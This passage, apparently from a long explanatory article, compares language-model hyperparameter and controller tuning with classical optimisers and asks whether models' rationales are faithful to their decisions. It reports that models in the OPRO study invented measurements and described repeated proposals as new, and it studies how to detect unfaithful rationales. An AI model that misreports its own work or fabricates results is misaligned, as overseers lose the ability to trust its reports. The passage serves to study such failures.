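# How reliably language models reason from measurements, and whether their stated reasons match their decisions

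## What happens when a language model tunes a setting and explains its choice?

Many machines and programs have numerical settings that somebody must choose before they run. A neural network has a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves its weights. A controller for a motor or a spacecraft has gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error. People can rarely work out the best values from theory, so they run the system, measure how well it did, change a setting and run it again. In machine learning, these settings are called hyperparameters, and the search for good values is called hyperparameter optimisation.

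Since about 2023, researchers have been tuning settings with large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Such a model has a prior, meaning that it favors certain values before it receives any measurements. It can also write a rationale, a passage that gives a reason for a change or comments on a result. For example, it might write, "the loss became unstable above 0.01, so I halve the learning rate." This gives an engineer an explanation that a list of numbers does not, but the explanation may be wrong about the training run and about why the model picked the value.

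### The tuning loop

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 tuning tasks built from machine-learning research code, describes the procedure formally. It starts from a configuration *x*₀, one complete set of parameter values. A harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model, runs *x*₀ to get a score *y*₀, then stores the configuration, score and run logs as the first entry in a history. At step *k*, the model reads the whole history up to *k* − 1 and proposes a new configuration *x*ₖ. The harness checks that the proposal lies within the allowed values, runs it, and adds the outcome to the history. In this benchmark, the model gets five such steps.

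The measured results in the history are the model's feedback. In this kind of loop, the model's weights don't change between steps, so anything it uses from earlier trials must be in the prompt as text.

A language model can tune settings without giving reasons. LLMTuna, the tuner described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), gives the model an ordered list of configurations and scores, along with material such as the training code. The model returns the next configuration in a fixed JSON format that leaves no room for prose. Other systems require reasons. In *ATTUNE* (2026), which speeds up the training of language models, the agent states a hypothesis, launches one change and diagnoses the result, while fixed checks outside the agent determine which measurements count. The planning prompt in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) instructs the model to give a rationale and up to five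 hypotheses alongside the candidate configurations.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, require more explanation than any of these. Their agent tunes the training of spacecraft control policies, and each proposal must include a hypothesis, an expected mechanism, a comparison with the best result so far and a numerical prediction of what would count as failure. The model commits to that number before the run, so the measurement can contradict it, whereas a reason written after the model has seen the result can be made to fit.

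### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

Random search, the simplest alternative, draws every configuration independently from a fixed range and keeps the best. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that it makes better use of trials than a regular grid does, and attributed this to most hyperparameters having little effect on the result. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tries just three values of it in nine runs, while nine random draws try nine. The paper proposed random search as the natural baseline for any method that learns from its earlier trials.

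Random search needs enough trials to work well. The chance that at least one of *n* random draws lands in the best 5 per cent of the range is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95 per cent for 60 draws but only 23 per cent for five. With five trials, a sensible guess about where to start helps a lot, which is one reason to expect a language model's prior to be useful.

Bayesian optimisation does use the history, by way of a statistical model. As Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes it, the method fits a surrogate to the results so far, typically a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untried configuration. An acquisition function turns μ and σ into a single figure of merit, and the method runs the configuration where that figure is highest. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat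 the best one so far, with a worse result counting as zero. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012), which applies the method to the tuning of machine-learning algorithms, notes that this has a closed form. For an error that should be as low as possible, with *f*\* the best error so far, it is

EI = (*f*\* − μ) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (*f*\* − μ)/σ

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best error is 0.41. A candidate with a predicted error of 0.41 and an uncertainty of 0.02 has an expected improvement of about 0.008. A candidate with a worse prediction, 0.45, and an uncertainty of 0.08 scores about 0.016, so the method tries that one. Frazier recommends the approach for runs that take minutes or hours and for fewer than 20 parameters, and it tolerates noise in the measurements.

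Jain and Linares put all of these methods into one notation, in which a tuner is a rule π that maps the history to the next configuration. Random search is the special case that ignores the history. In Bayesian optimisation, the choice of a point depends only on μ, σ and the acquisition function, so anyone can look these up to see why the method chose it. A language model provides no such record, so the only explanation available is the one it writes.

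Later comparisons of performance have had mixed results. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, found that classical methods consistently outperformed language models within a fixed search space. But the stronger agents that Huai and colleagues tested outperformed conventional baselines when each had five trials.

### A small example

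The numbers here are invented. A model tunes one setting, and lower error is better.

| Trial | Setting | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Each trial doubles the setting, so a logarithmic scale is natural. If *u* is the number of doublings from 0.4, the last three trials are at *u* = −1, 0 and 1. The parabola through them is 0.41 − 0.02*u* + 0.19*u*². Its lowest point is at *u* ≈ 0.05, or a setting of about 0.41.

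Suppose the model writes "error fell each time I raised the setting, so I raise it again" and proposes 1.6. That description would have been correct after trial 3, but in trial 4, the last row, the error rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

Noise limits what else the table can support. Suppose repeated runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.58 is too small to show whether 0.2 or 0.8 is the better setting. The rise in the measured result from 0.41 to 0.58 is 2.4 times that standard deviation and probably real. The estimate of 0.41 for the best setting differs from 0.40 only because of the gap between 0.62 and 0.58, and noise of this size could easily put the minimum anywhere from 0.39 to 0.44. The parabola also predicts a gain of only 0.0005 from moving to 0.41,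 a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. A model that proposes 0.41 "because the fit shows the optimum there" has done its algebra correctly but has almost no evidence for preferring 0.41 to 0.40.

Jain and Linares build a check of this kind into their loop. They run a fixed baseline under several random seeds and take the standard deviation σ of the scores. They then label each new result "confirmed" if it is better than the previous best by at least σ, "regressed" if it is worse by at least σ, and "within noise" otherwise. By that rule trial 4 regressed. The label takes little compute but is rather permissive. If the noise is Gaussian, a configuration no better than the one it is compared with will still be labelled "confirmed" after a single run about one time in four. They therefore accept a final result only if the average of fresh runs beats the baseline by 2σ.

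### Two claims in one sentence

The rationale in the example makes two claims. The first, "Error fell each time I raised the setting", is about the system, and the table shows whether it is true. The second, implied by the word "so", is about the decision. It claims that the falling error led the model to choose a higher value. Evidential support is agreement between a rationale's claims about the tuned system and the measurements. Faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated reasons and the factors that determined its decision.

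A model's rationale can be wrong about the system and still describe how the model made its decision, or it can be right about the system and misdescribe the decision. The model may have extrapolated from the first three rows and overlooked the fourth, in which case its explanation is false about the system but a fair account of the decision. In another case, it might write "the error turned upward between 0.4 and 0.8, so I stay close to 0.4", which correctly describes the table. But the stated reason played no part in the choice if the model would have proposed something near 0.4 whatever the scores were, because it had a prior for values of that size.

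A reader can catch the overlooked row by checking the model's explanation against the table. That check can't reveal that the model chose 0.4 out of habit, because everything in that explanation matches the table. To detect the habit, someone has to change the scores, ask the model again and see whether it proposes a different value.

Which fault does more harm depends on how the reader uses the explanation. Someone collecting lessons about the system, such as "values above 0.8 hurt", needs evidential support and doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its proposal. Someone deciding whether to let the model run the next hundred trials unsupervised needs faithfulness, because a model that ignores its measurements will keep ignoring them when the results change.

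### Faithfulness and plausibility

The term faithfulness comes from research on interpreting language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to separate it from plausibility. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness, as they define it, is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

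Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, which bears directly on how to read tuning logs. People who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation, and anyone else can only report whether it sounds right. An explanation's usefulness does not measure its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

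They also warn against grading explanations by what the model *should* have done, since an explanation of a wrong decision ought to show the wrong reasoning. When a model explains a tuning choice, reading the table correctly therefore shouldn't count towards faithfulness. An explanation can also be plausible without being supported by the evidence. A tired reader could miss the fourth row, as the model did, and find "error fell each time" convincing even though the table doesn't support it.

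Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the definition relies on a model's "reasoning process", which has no standard account. For a tuning decision, it is usually enough to ask which inputs would have changed the proposed value had they been different. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any readable explanation simplifies the process behind a decision, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation and the process differ. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A tuning model could plausibly give faithful reasons when it moves away from a setting that crashed a run and unfaithful ones when it chooses between 0.40 and 0.41.

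### Where the method came from

Most later work cites the version of the loop called OPRO, short for "optimisation by prompting", from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Most of that paper is about searching for better prompt wording, but it opens with a numerical task small enough to follow by hand. Yang and colleagues generated 50 data points from a noisy straight line, *y* = *wx* + *b* + ε, with *x* running from 1 to 50. The model had to find *w* and *b*. It was given only pairs of values for *w* and *b* and the resulting errors, not the formula, because a model that sees the formula can often calculate the answer directly.

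The search began with five random pairs between 10 and 20. At each step the prompt listed the 20 best pairs so far with their errors, ordered from worst to best, and asked for a pair that was not listed and had a lower error. The harness sent the same prompt eight times per step to get up to eight proposals. In experiments on prompt wording, Yang and colleagues found that listing the best entries of such a history last worked better than listing them first or in random order, possibly because models give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. Showing the scores also worked better than showing only the ranking.

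GPT-4, the strongest of the three models in the regression test, needed on average 4 steps and 17 distinct (*w*, *b*) pairs when the answer was *w* = 15, *b* = 14, inside the starting range. It needed about 50 steps and 116 pairs when the answer was *w* = 36, *b* = −1, outside it. These results show that the models made some effective use of the numbers, but performed poorly by the standards of numerical methods. The error is a quadratic function of *w* and *b*, so a solver can determine it completely from six well-chosen measurements and take the seventh at the minimum. Yang and colleagues said explicitly that they did not aim to beat specialised solvers.

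Yang and colleagues' appendix on failures is now more useful than their scores. The models made up measurements, writing that "the function value at (5, 3) is 15" when it was not. They also repeated pairs they had already tried, against instructions, and sometimes did so in an answer that contained the sentence "I will provide a new pair that is different". This is an early recorded case of a tuning model misdescribing its own proposal, though the sentence announces the proposal rather than giving a reason for it. Yang and colleagues also report that when the output compared the proposed pair with the old ones, the proposed pair was almost always new. They give no counts, so the appendix shows that these failures happened but not how often.

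Other searches got stuck because they kept moving in one direction. GPT-4 did well partly because it continued trends. If the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), it was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4). The same habit fails when two parameters have to move together. Suppose, with invented figures again, that *w* is 1 too low and *b* is 25 too high. The two mistakes largely cancel, and the total squared error, ignoring noise, is about 10,400. Raising *w* by 1 alone increases it to about 31,000, and lowering *b* by 5 alone increases it to about 11,900. Raising *w* by 1 and lowering *b* by 25 together reduces it to zero. Yang and colleagues report that the models often proposed only to increase *w* or only to decrease *b*, and stalled at points like this.

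Something similar happened on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, in a version with its minimum at (20, 400). From starting points between 10 and 20, the models cut both *x* and *y* drastically, which improved the result enormously, and then settled near (0, 0), where the function still has a value of 400. From there, the value falls along the curve *y* = *x*² toward the minimum. Moving to (5, 25) lowers it to 225, but increasing only *x*, to (5, 0), raises it to 850.

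Two early follow-ups were cautious about how much the models used the history. Guo and Tsai (2023), in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, ran a similar loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and suggested that knowledge from training mattered more than the information in the prompt. Their evidence was indirect, because it was that the models carried out gradient descent, a textbook method, better than a search procedure whose rules the researchers had devised. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the True Potential*, judged the models of the time weak on purely numerical problems.

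Simple code can now remedy some of the OPRO failures. The harness of Jain and Linares rejects any configuration that the agent has already tried, even if the agent describes it as new. A search that keeps drifting in one direction is harder to screen out because each proposal is valid on its own. Ferreira and colleagues still observed in 2026 that language models struggle to keep track of an optimisation from one trial to the next.

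## How well do language models tune numerical settings compared with standard algorithms?

A fair comparison gives every method the same parameters, allowed ranges, number of trials and starting information. Starting information is the easiest condition to miss. The comparison also repeats each run with several random seeds, because a single good result may be luck.

Standard algorithms have usually beaten language models that work alone on a fixed list of numerical settings. The models do better with very few trials, or when they can use information that standard algorithms can't, such as program code or a machine's equations. Most of the unfavourable results come from small models or models with their reasoning switched off, so these results are weaker evidence about the newest systems.

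### Tuning a small neural network

Ferreira and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons. In their task, called autoresearch, a language model of about 50 million parameters is trained for five minutes and then scored on bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unseen text (lower is better). Each tuning method had 24 hours of training time, enough for nearly 300 full-length trials, and ran with three seeds. All started from the same default configuration, which scores about 0.991. The search space had 14 settings, including the network's depth, its batch sizes and several learning rates.

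Three of the standard algorithms learn from the configurations they have already tried. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides these into a better and a worse group and proposes values that are much more common in the better group. SMAC is a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses a random forest instead of a Gaussian process. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, draws configurations from a multivariate normal distribution, moves the mean towards those that scored well, and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement.

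Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model within Bayesian optimisation to predict the scores of untried configurations. They also tested a simpler agent that reads the past trials and proposes the next configuration. All the language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Best bits per byte (mean ± s.d.) | Trials that ran out of memory |
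|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Simple agent | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The three standard algorithms that learn perform much better than the other methods. Among the language-model methods, only the simple agent is clearly worse than random search. The two LLAMBO versions differ from random search by less than the spread between seeds.

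A configuration that needs too much memory crashes within about 30 seconds. The original LLAMBO crashed on nearly half its trials, only a little less often than random search, even though it had access to its earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that models of this size fail to learn which regions are unsafe. The Optuna version of LLAMBO is weaker evidence, because it doesn't pass failed trials to the part of the method that predicts scores.

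They also conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying varied configurations, but only some of the results in the table support this. SMAC crashed on 36 per cent of its trials and came second, while the simple agent almost never crashed and came last. The agent did poorly because it barely changed the settings from one trial to the next. With each setting's range scaled to length 1, its average step was 0.057, a tenth of CMA-ES's. After some 290 trials, it had improved on the default by about 0.0006, compared with about 0.014 for TPE.

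Two features of the set-up limit how far these results apply to language models in general. Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode and prompted the simple agent to give a configuration with no explanation, so the model had to produce 14 numbers without first working anything out in text. The strongest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never tuned the fixed list alone, but only edited code or shared the search with CMA-ES.

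### Functions with no familiar meaning

A language model trained on thousands of training scripts can suggest a roughly sensible learning rate from that data, but for an arbitrary mathematical function it must rely on the scores. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on such functions, using an OPRO-style loop.

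They chose four standard test functions, each with 2, 5 and 10 variables, and ran five seeds of each, or 60 runs per model. A run began with eight random points and continued for 200 rounds of eight proposals, which makes 1,608 evaluations. The standard algorithms had the same number. The score was

*r* = (*f*ᵢₙᵢₜ − *f*_best) / (*f*ᵢₙᵢₜ − *f*ₒₚₜ),

where *f*ᵢₙᵢₜ is the best value among the starting points, *f*_best is the best value at the end and *f*ₒₚₜ is the known minimum. A score of 1 means that the method closed the whole gap. These are the averages over the four functions:

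| Method | 2 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Random search | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.864 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.896 | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.529 |

Random search, which chooses settings without using earlier results, has a higher average than every language model in every column. Its lead over GPT-5-mini is negligible with two variables but large with ten.

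The weakness is easy to see on the Sphere function, whose value rises with the squared distance from its lowest point. With ten variables, CMA-ES solved it completely, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.200 after 1,600 proposals, meaning it closed a fifth of the gap between the starting value and the minimum. Because the value depends on squared distance, that still leaves a search at about 89 per cent of its original distance from the lowest point (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

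GPT-5-mini's scores fell steeply as the number of variables grew, which fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that language models scale badly with dimension. DeepSeek-V4 barely declined and scored slightly higher with five variables than with two, so the steep fall isn't common to all models.

When the harness couldn't parse a reply as a list of numbers, it substituted a random variation of an earlier point. This happened 690 times in 12,000 calls for Qwen3.5, 56 times for DeepSeek-V4 and 11 times for GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as stagnant if its final score was below 0.2, which was true of 16 of Qwen3.5's 60 runs, five of GPT-5-mini's and one of DeepSeek-V4's. Formatting errors don't explain all the stagnant runs, because four of Qwen3.5's five runs on the two-variable Sphere stalled near their starting value even though every reply could be parsed.

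The models were also slower, taking between 12 and 30 minutes per run on average, compared with a few seconds for a standard algorithm. That difference alone is reason enough to use the standard algorithm when a computer can evaluate the function in microseconds, but it matters less when each trial takes an hour of training.

As in the autoresearch comparison, the models had little chance to reason. Zhang and colleagues disabled the thinking modes of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 and set GPT-5-mini to its lowest reasoning effort, arguing that the task calls for numbers rather than extended verbal reasoning. That choice is open to question because, although a few well-chosen measurements are enough to calculate the lowest point of the Sphere, as in OPRO's straight-line task, the calculation takes some algebra. The results therefore don't show how well the same models would do if they could calculate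 before answering.

### The value of a good first guess

Supporters of language-model tuning often claim that the models need fewer trials because they start from sensible values. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) examines where that early advantage comes from. The study used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the adviser on eight classification datasets, with five seeds each. The search covered four types of classifier and their settings.

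The adviser led after one evaluation because of its fixed starting configuration, a random forest of 100 trees, which the program always tries before consulting the language model. That default averaged 88.7 per cent accuracy, against 83.7 for random search and 86.7 for TPE. (These figures come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest.) Rodrigues and colleagues point out that earlier language-model tuners also start from a fixed default, so their reported early leads may have the same source.

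The model's own proposals added 0.40 percentage points over the 12-evaluation budget. On held-out test data, they showed no measurable improvement over the default, with a difference of −0.01 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.19).

Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default as its first trial. The adviser led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, but the lead was gone by five, and by 12 the adviser was 0.37 points behind. Even without the default, random search and the two Bayesian methods matched the adviser by 12 evaluations and reached about 90 per cent by 40. The adviser gained almost nothing after its fifth evaluation. When Rodrigues and colleagues extended its run to 40 evaluations on four of the datasets, it improved by at most 0.24 points.

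A very small budget changes the comparison, because a standard algorithm may not have started to learn from its trials. The versions of TPE and Gaussian-process optimisation that Rodrigues and colleagues used draw their first ten configurations at random by default, so with only five trials they amount to random search. This may partly explain why the stronger agents did well in AgentHPOBench, which allowed five trials per method. Those agents could also read the run logs, where an error message or a loss curve can be more informative than a final score. Their success is compatible with the poor results over hundreds of trials in autoresearch, but a comparison with an algorithm that starts from a carefully chosen default would be more informative.

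### Controllers and the choice of baseline

Controller tuning is a harder test for language models because engineers already have formulas for much of it. In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) deliberately included the classical methods most likely to make a language model unnecessary. They used open models of up to 14 billion parameters, which a factory can run on its own hardware, and did most of the work with Qwen3-14B.

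The easy case was a chemical reactor with a single control loop. The classical method, relay tuning, switches the input back and forth until the system oscillates, then calculates the controller's gains from the size and period of the oscillation. Relay tuning gave a tracking error of 0.106, close to the best known value of 0.102. The language model's error was 0.162 after 18 rounds of feedback.

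The hard case has four connected water tanks and two pumps. Each pump affects both controlled levels, and the task is to raise one level while lowering the other. The tuner chooses four gains to minimize the tracking error plus 0.75 times the total pump movement. This sum is 22.7 when the pumps are left alone.

With only its scores as feedback, the language model ended at 29.7, worse than doing nothing. Shu and colleagues then described in the prompt how strongly each pump moves each level, and added that one loop should dominate the other. With that help, the model reached 16.9 in 18 trials, consistently over ten seeds. The table compares this with other methods, including differential evolution, which keeps a population of configurations and makes new ones by adding the differences between old ones.

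| Method | Trials | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with process description | 18 | 16.9 |
| Differential evolution | 40 | 25.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 40 | 23.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 250 | 18.5 |
| Differential evolution | 360 | 13.3 |
| Language model, then local optimiser | about 420 | 12.0 |
| Virtual reference feedback tuning, then local optimiser | about 270 | 11.1 |

The model used far fewer trials than differential evolution (18 against 360), but it had a description of the process and the optimisers did not. Shu and colleagues put similar knowledge into a simple program, which tried 40 combinations in which one loop dominated and refined only the best. It reached a cost of 12.15 in 198 trials. They note that somebody had to choose the grid, which happened to contain a suitable ratio between the gains.

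The prompt also contained a more specific clue, an example answer that Shu and colleagues had included to show the required format. It had a gain of 200 for one loop and 8 for the other, and the model's answers were similarly lopsided. After a reviewer pointed this out, they replaced the example with equal gains of 50 and removed the hint about dominance. In five new runs, the ratio between the gains never exceeded about 4 to 1. The average cost improved slightly, to 13.9, although the results varied more. Shu and colleagues withdrew their claim that the model had reliably inferred the structure from the measurements.

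The best method in the table, virtual reference feedback tuning, dates from 2002 and needs hardly any search. The engineer moves the pumps through a series of random steps and records the voltages *u* and the levels *y*. The engineer also chooses a time constant τ, which says how quickly the finished system should respond. From the recorded levels, the method works backwards to the targets that would have produced them if the system already responded at that speed. Subtracting the levels from those imaginary targets gives an imaginary error *e*. The gains *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ then come from an ordinary least-squares fit of

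*K*ₚ *e*[*k*] + *K*ᵢ Σ *e*[*j*] Δ*t* ≈ *u*[*k*],

where the sum runs over all time steps up to *k*. A local optimiser refines the result.

The engineer still has to pick τ, and Shu and colleagues tested whether the language model could do it. They gave it the measured rise times, meaning how long the levels took to complete 63.2 per cent of each change. The model chose a usable value in eight of ten cases and reached its text limit before answering in the other two. Taking the median of the same rise times worked in all ten cases, with an average final cost of 11.17, compared with 11.19 for the model's eight successes.

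The test was easy to pass. In the one case that Shu and colleagues checked across the whole range, any τ from 60 to 600 seconds led to nearly the same result after refinement. Because a much cruder guess would have passed, the test can't show that the model reads rise times as well as a median does. It does show that using a model brought no benefit, which was clear only from the comparison with a one-line formula.

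The model did better on a larger problem, a simulated system with three inputs and three outputs. The model plus a local optimiser needed about 294 trials and succeeded in nine of ten runs, while differential evolution needed about 2,400 trials to become reliable. The local optimiser alone succeeded from 7 of 20 ordinary starting points, using about 600 trials per starting point, or roughly 1,700 per success. The model therefore saved many trials here, though Shu and colleagues did not run virtual reference feedback tuning on this system.

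### Newer models and larger problems

Rodrigues and colleagues repeated their experiment with seven models, and the results on one dataset, called vehicle, differed from those on the others. Random search reached 82.4 per cent test accuracy on it after 40 evaluations. Claude Haiku finished at 73.3 per cent, about the same as the default settings, and giving it 40 evaluations didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0 per cent within 12 proposals, but GPT-5-chat, also a large model, reached only 75.1 per cent.

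Rodrigues and colleagues advise against using a language model for this kind of tuning, but their main comparison uses Haiku, which random search with the same default had beaten. Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, averaged 89.9 per cent in cross-validation over all eight datasets. By their figures, random search reached roughly 89.5 per cent after a similar number of evaluations. Almost all of Sonnet's lead comes from one dataset, vehicle, and without it the seven models tie. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the case for the stronger models depends on this dataset.

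Model strength also mattered when Ferreira and colleagues let the agent rewrite the whole training script, including the architecture and training procedure as well as the 14 settings. A very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, stayed at the default score. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.9814 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 ± 0.0027. Ferreira and colleagues say that Opus still falls short of TPE, at 0.9768 ± 0.0019, but with three seeds a difference of 0.0002 is too small to separate the two methods. TPE matched Opus while adjusting only the 14 settings, whereas Opus could change anything in the script. The budget also excluded the time the language models spent writing.

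The most striking favourable result comes from much newer models. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable to set the 253 weights of a neural network that steers a tractor. The network had been trained with reinforcement learning for a machine whose wheels start to turn 0.2 seconds after a steering command. The target tractor's wheels take 0.45 seconds to start and then turn more slowly. Each model had 25 simulated evaluations, with no gradients and no ability to run code.

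Both models repaired the network. In separate sessions, both also turned a network whose weights were all zero into a working controller, while an evolution strategy with the same budget failed to find one. The controllers then steered the real tractor without human intervention. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but used far more simulation.

No method could learn the separate effects of 253 weights from 25 scores, so the models can't have succeeded by trial and error alone. Oksanen's prompt gave them the tractor's equations and some control theory. When they started from zero, the models produced sparse networks with a classical control structure, much as an engineer would, so they had far fewer than 253 real choices to make. An evolution strategy can't use equations given in a prompt, so beating it is weak evidence of how the models would compare with an engineer or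 a program that can use them. Pure pursuit, a geometric steering rule with one parameter, had errors of about the same size on the real tractor.

Four sessions are also very few. A model with a true success rate of only 47 per cent would succeed in all four about one time in 20. Oksanen also used the two repair sessions to develop the prompt, so they are not independent tests of it. Repair without any simulated feedback worked only occasionally, which suggests that the measurements helped, but the prompt for that test also left out the control theory, and Oksanen did not test the two changes separately.

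The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Rodrigues and colleagues cite work by Srinivasan and Menzies in which language models were competitive only below about a dozen parameters. GPT-5-mini struggled with ten when it had only scores. The tractor models handled 253 because they could work out most of the design before the first trial. But there are limits to how much models can work out this way. Oksanen reports that Liu and Yang found GPT-6 Astra could reliably read a network of 353 weights, but read one with 3,457 less well.

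### Sharing the search with a standard algorithm

A language model can also handle part of a search and leave the rest to an optimiser. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a simple evolution strategy that keeps one solution, adds random noise to it and accepts the new version if it is better. The language model only adjusted the amount of noise, choosing from a short list of actions every 20 rounds. On functions with 20 variables, the same three models that had done badly alone averaged between 0.495 and 0.511 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.417 for a fixed amount of noise and 0.442 for the best controller trained by machine learning.

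The comparison leaves out the textbook method for this task, the one-fifth success rule, which increases the noise when more than a fifth of recent attempts succeed and reduces it otherwise. Given the result with the median, it would be unwise to credit the language models until someone has tested that rule.

Ferreira and colleagues built a more ambitious hybrid, called Centaur. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30 per cent of trials, the language model sees the proposal, along with CMA-ES's current mean, step size and covariance matrix and a selection of past results, and may replace the proposal with its own. Qwen3.5-27B replaced every proposal it saw. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whether or not its proposal was replaced.

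Centaur scored 0.9763 ± 0.0005 with Qwen3.5-27B, which is indistinguishable from TPE's score. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 0.9739 ± 0.0012, the best average in the study. This lead over TPE is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is promising but not conclusive with three seeds.

When Qwen3.5-27B made between 10 and 50 per cent of the proposals, the scores were all between 0.9746 and 0.9763, though most of these figures come from only two seeds. When it made 80 per cent, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost the default.

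Ferreira and colleagues describe one successful replacement in detail. CMA-ES had proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and picked an attention pattern that uses less memory. These changes were useful, but the model could have made them without looking at any scores. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues analysed, the model made 32 per cent of the proposals and found 25 per cent of the improvements, so its proposals were not unusually productive overall. The researchers varied how often the model took a turn but not what it could see, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the measurements from the benefit of what the model already knew.

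## Does the next choice depend on the measurements or on prior knowledge?

A good final score doesn't show whether a model chose its trials using the measurements or prior knowledge. Suppose a model tries 20 sensible learning rates in an order it would have followed whatever the scores were. The harness keeps the best result, so the best score improves over the 20 trials even though no score influenced any choice.

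Researchers have to alter the measurements to find out how much they contribute to a model's next choice, and the results conflict. An experiment on models from 2024 found that false measurements did not make the models perform worse, which suggests that the models weren't using the true ones. Later experiments found that newer models do respond to the measurements. In one, the measurements accounted for about half of the model's advantage over random choice. In another experiment, on five models, they accounted for between a tenth and a fifth.

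### The permuted-feedback test

The permuted-feedback test shuffles the scores among the configurations the model has already tried. The model still sees the same configurations and the same set of scores, with the same best, worst and average, but the link between each configuration and its score is gone.

In the invented table of four trials, the error was lowest at a setting of 0.4. Shuffling the same four errors can give 0.41 at a setting of 0.1, 0.58 at 0.2, 0.62 at 0.4 and 0.90 at 0.8. The error now rises each time the setting doubles, so a tuner that uses the measurements should next try a setting below 0.1. A model that proposes about 0.4 for both tables is relying on its prior knowledge.

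A researcher can let a whole search run on permuted feedback and compare the final results, which shows whether the true feedback helped. A cheaper version asks only for the next proposal and measures how far it moves. This shows whether the model reacts to the scores, but the reaction may be useless. (Permuted scores can also expose a rationale that cites results the model didn't use, but the experiments here concern only the choices.)

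Some researchers hide the scores instead of shuffling them. Shuffled scores are misinformation, so a model that relies on feedback should do worse with them than with no scores. The performance gap between true and shuffled feedback therefore combines the benefit of good information with the damage from bad information. Separating the two effects requires a third condition with no scores.

### Gene experiments with no visible effect

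The dispute began in biology with *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which described an agent that looks for genes whose disruption changes a chosen property of a cell, such as how fast it grows. The agent picks a batch of genes, reads the results and picks the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was on average 21 per cent better than Bayesian optimisation at picking relevant genes.

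Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether this depended on the results of earlier batches. They ran a version of the agent without external tools on five datasets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, and a gene counted as a hit if its measured effect passed a threshold. In the control condition, they permuted the measured values and the labels that marked genes as hits. The table gives the number of hits, averaged over five runs.

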